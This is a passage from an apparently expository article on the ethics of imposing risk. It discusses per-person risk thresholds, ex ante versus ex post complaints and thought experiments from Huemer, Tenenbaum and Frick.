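| 3 | 27 | 60 | 33 |
| 7 | 63 | 70 | 7 |
| 8 | 72 | 71.1 | −0.9 |

The best plan is to kill two skiers and let the third avalanche fall. The third group's lives count for less only because the shooter has already saved two other groups, so the past matters much as it does under a lifetime allowance. Lee-Stronach acknowledges the problem and replies that the value of doing good can depend on whether one does wrong in doing it. That may explain why a rescue counts for less when it wrongs somebody, but not why the third group should count for less than the first.

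### Whom the risk falls on

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply by looking at the risk to each person instead of the total. They start from the idea that claims against being wronged belong to individuals. Each skier has such a claim, but the two together do not have an additional one. In their view, since each skier faces a 9 per cent risk of being wronged, the shooter may kill both, with one bullet or two. Criminal courts are also acceptable, because they expose each defendant to only a small risk of wrongful punishment.

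Suppose somebody takes 100 risks, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one death is 9.5 per cent whether the risks fall on 100 people or on one. But one person who bears all 100 risks faces the full 9.5 per cent, and so has a much stronger complaint than any of 100 people who each face 0.1 per cent. Huemer points out that the original contradiction therefore returns whenever two risks to the same person are each acceptable but together exceed the threshold.

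His stronger objection concerns large groups. A soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it costs. No one may be exposed to more than a 10 per cent risk of being wrongly killed:

| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 | no |
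| Bomb 500 people, who are either all civilians or all fighters | 10% | 50 | yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities of a million people, chosen at random | 10% | 1,000,000 | yes |

The rule forbids by far the least harmful tactic. Tenenbaum makes the same point with a trip to buy running shoes. Driving there would release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, less than the risk of an ordinary car journey, but the driver obviously shouldn't go.

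These cases show that a limit on each person's risk isn't enough on its own. Someone could combine it with a limit on total expected harm, as the rules for rocket launches do, which would rule out both the city and the virus. The combination would still forbid shooting the brother at 10.1 per cent, so if the other two tactics are also forbidden, the war goes on. An absolute limit for each person always has some drawback of this kind.

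### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Tenenbaum's deeper objection is that spreading a risk doesn't prevent it from harming someone. If the virus kills, the particular person who dies can object to having died for a pair of shoes. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's complaints by their prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what they end up suffering (*ex post*).

Both sides judge a decision by what the agent could know when making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs. One will almost certainly relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should prescribe the first, even though one of the others would certainly work better. People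 who judge by outcomes can agree, because their point is that someone who exposes a million people to a small risk already knows that some of them will probably be harmed, even without knowing who.

In 2015 the philosopher Johann Frick discussed a choice between two vaccines for a million children who would otherwise die. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Beforehand, every child has reason to prefer the second. Afterwards, about 1,000 children will have died, and each will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg would have had. Frick judged the vaccines by each child's prospects beforehand and favoured the second.

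Judging a risk by each person's prospects makes it matter whether we know who will die. If a genetic test showed which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, their prospects would change to certain death, and Frick's verdict would change too. This amounts to rejecting step 8 of Tarsney's chain. Tarsney thinks it extremely implausible that people may kill for a good cause only as long as they avoid finding out who will die. A defender can reply that the vaccine was a good choice for every child before the test but is a terrible one for 1,000 of them afterwards.

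People's prospects also change as a series of risks unfolds. A thousand villagers might agree to a lottery in which a doctor performs a fatal experiment on the loser to cure a disease that would otherwise kill ten of them. The lottery cuts each villager's chance of death from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. After the draw, though, one known person faces certain death. Frick argued that a plan must be justifiable at every stage, given people's prospects at that point, so the doctor must not perform the experiment.

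Checking each stage protects the loser of the lottery, but it does less for someone who faces the same small risk every day. If that person faces a 0.1 per cent risk on each of 100 days, someone judging the risk afresh each morning would find it acceptable every time. But on the first morning, the person's risk over the whole period is 9.5 per cent. Anyone who has to justify the risk to them needs to defend both the daily risk and the total.
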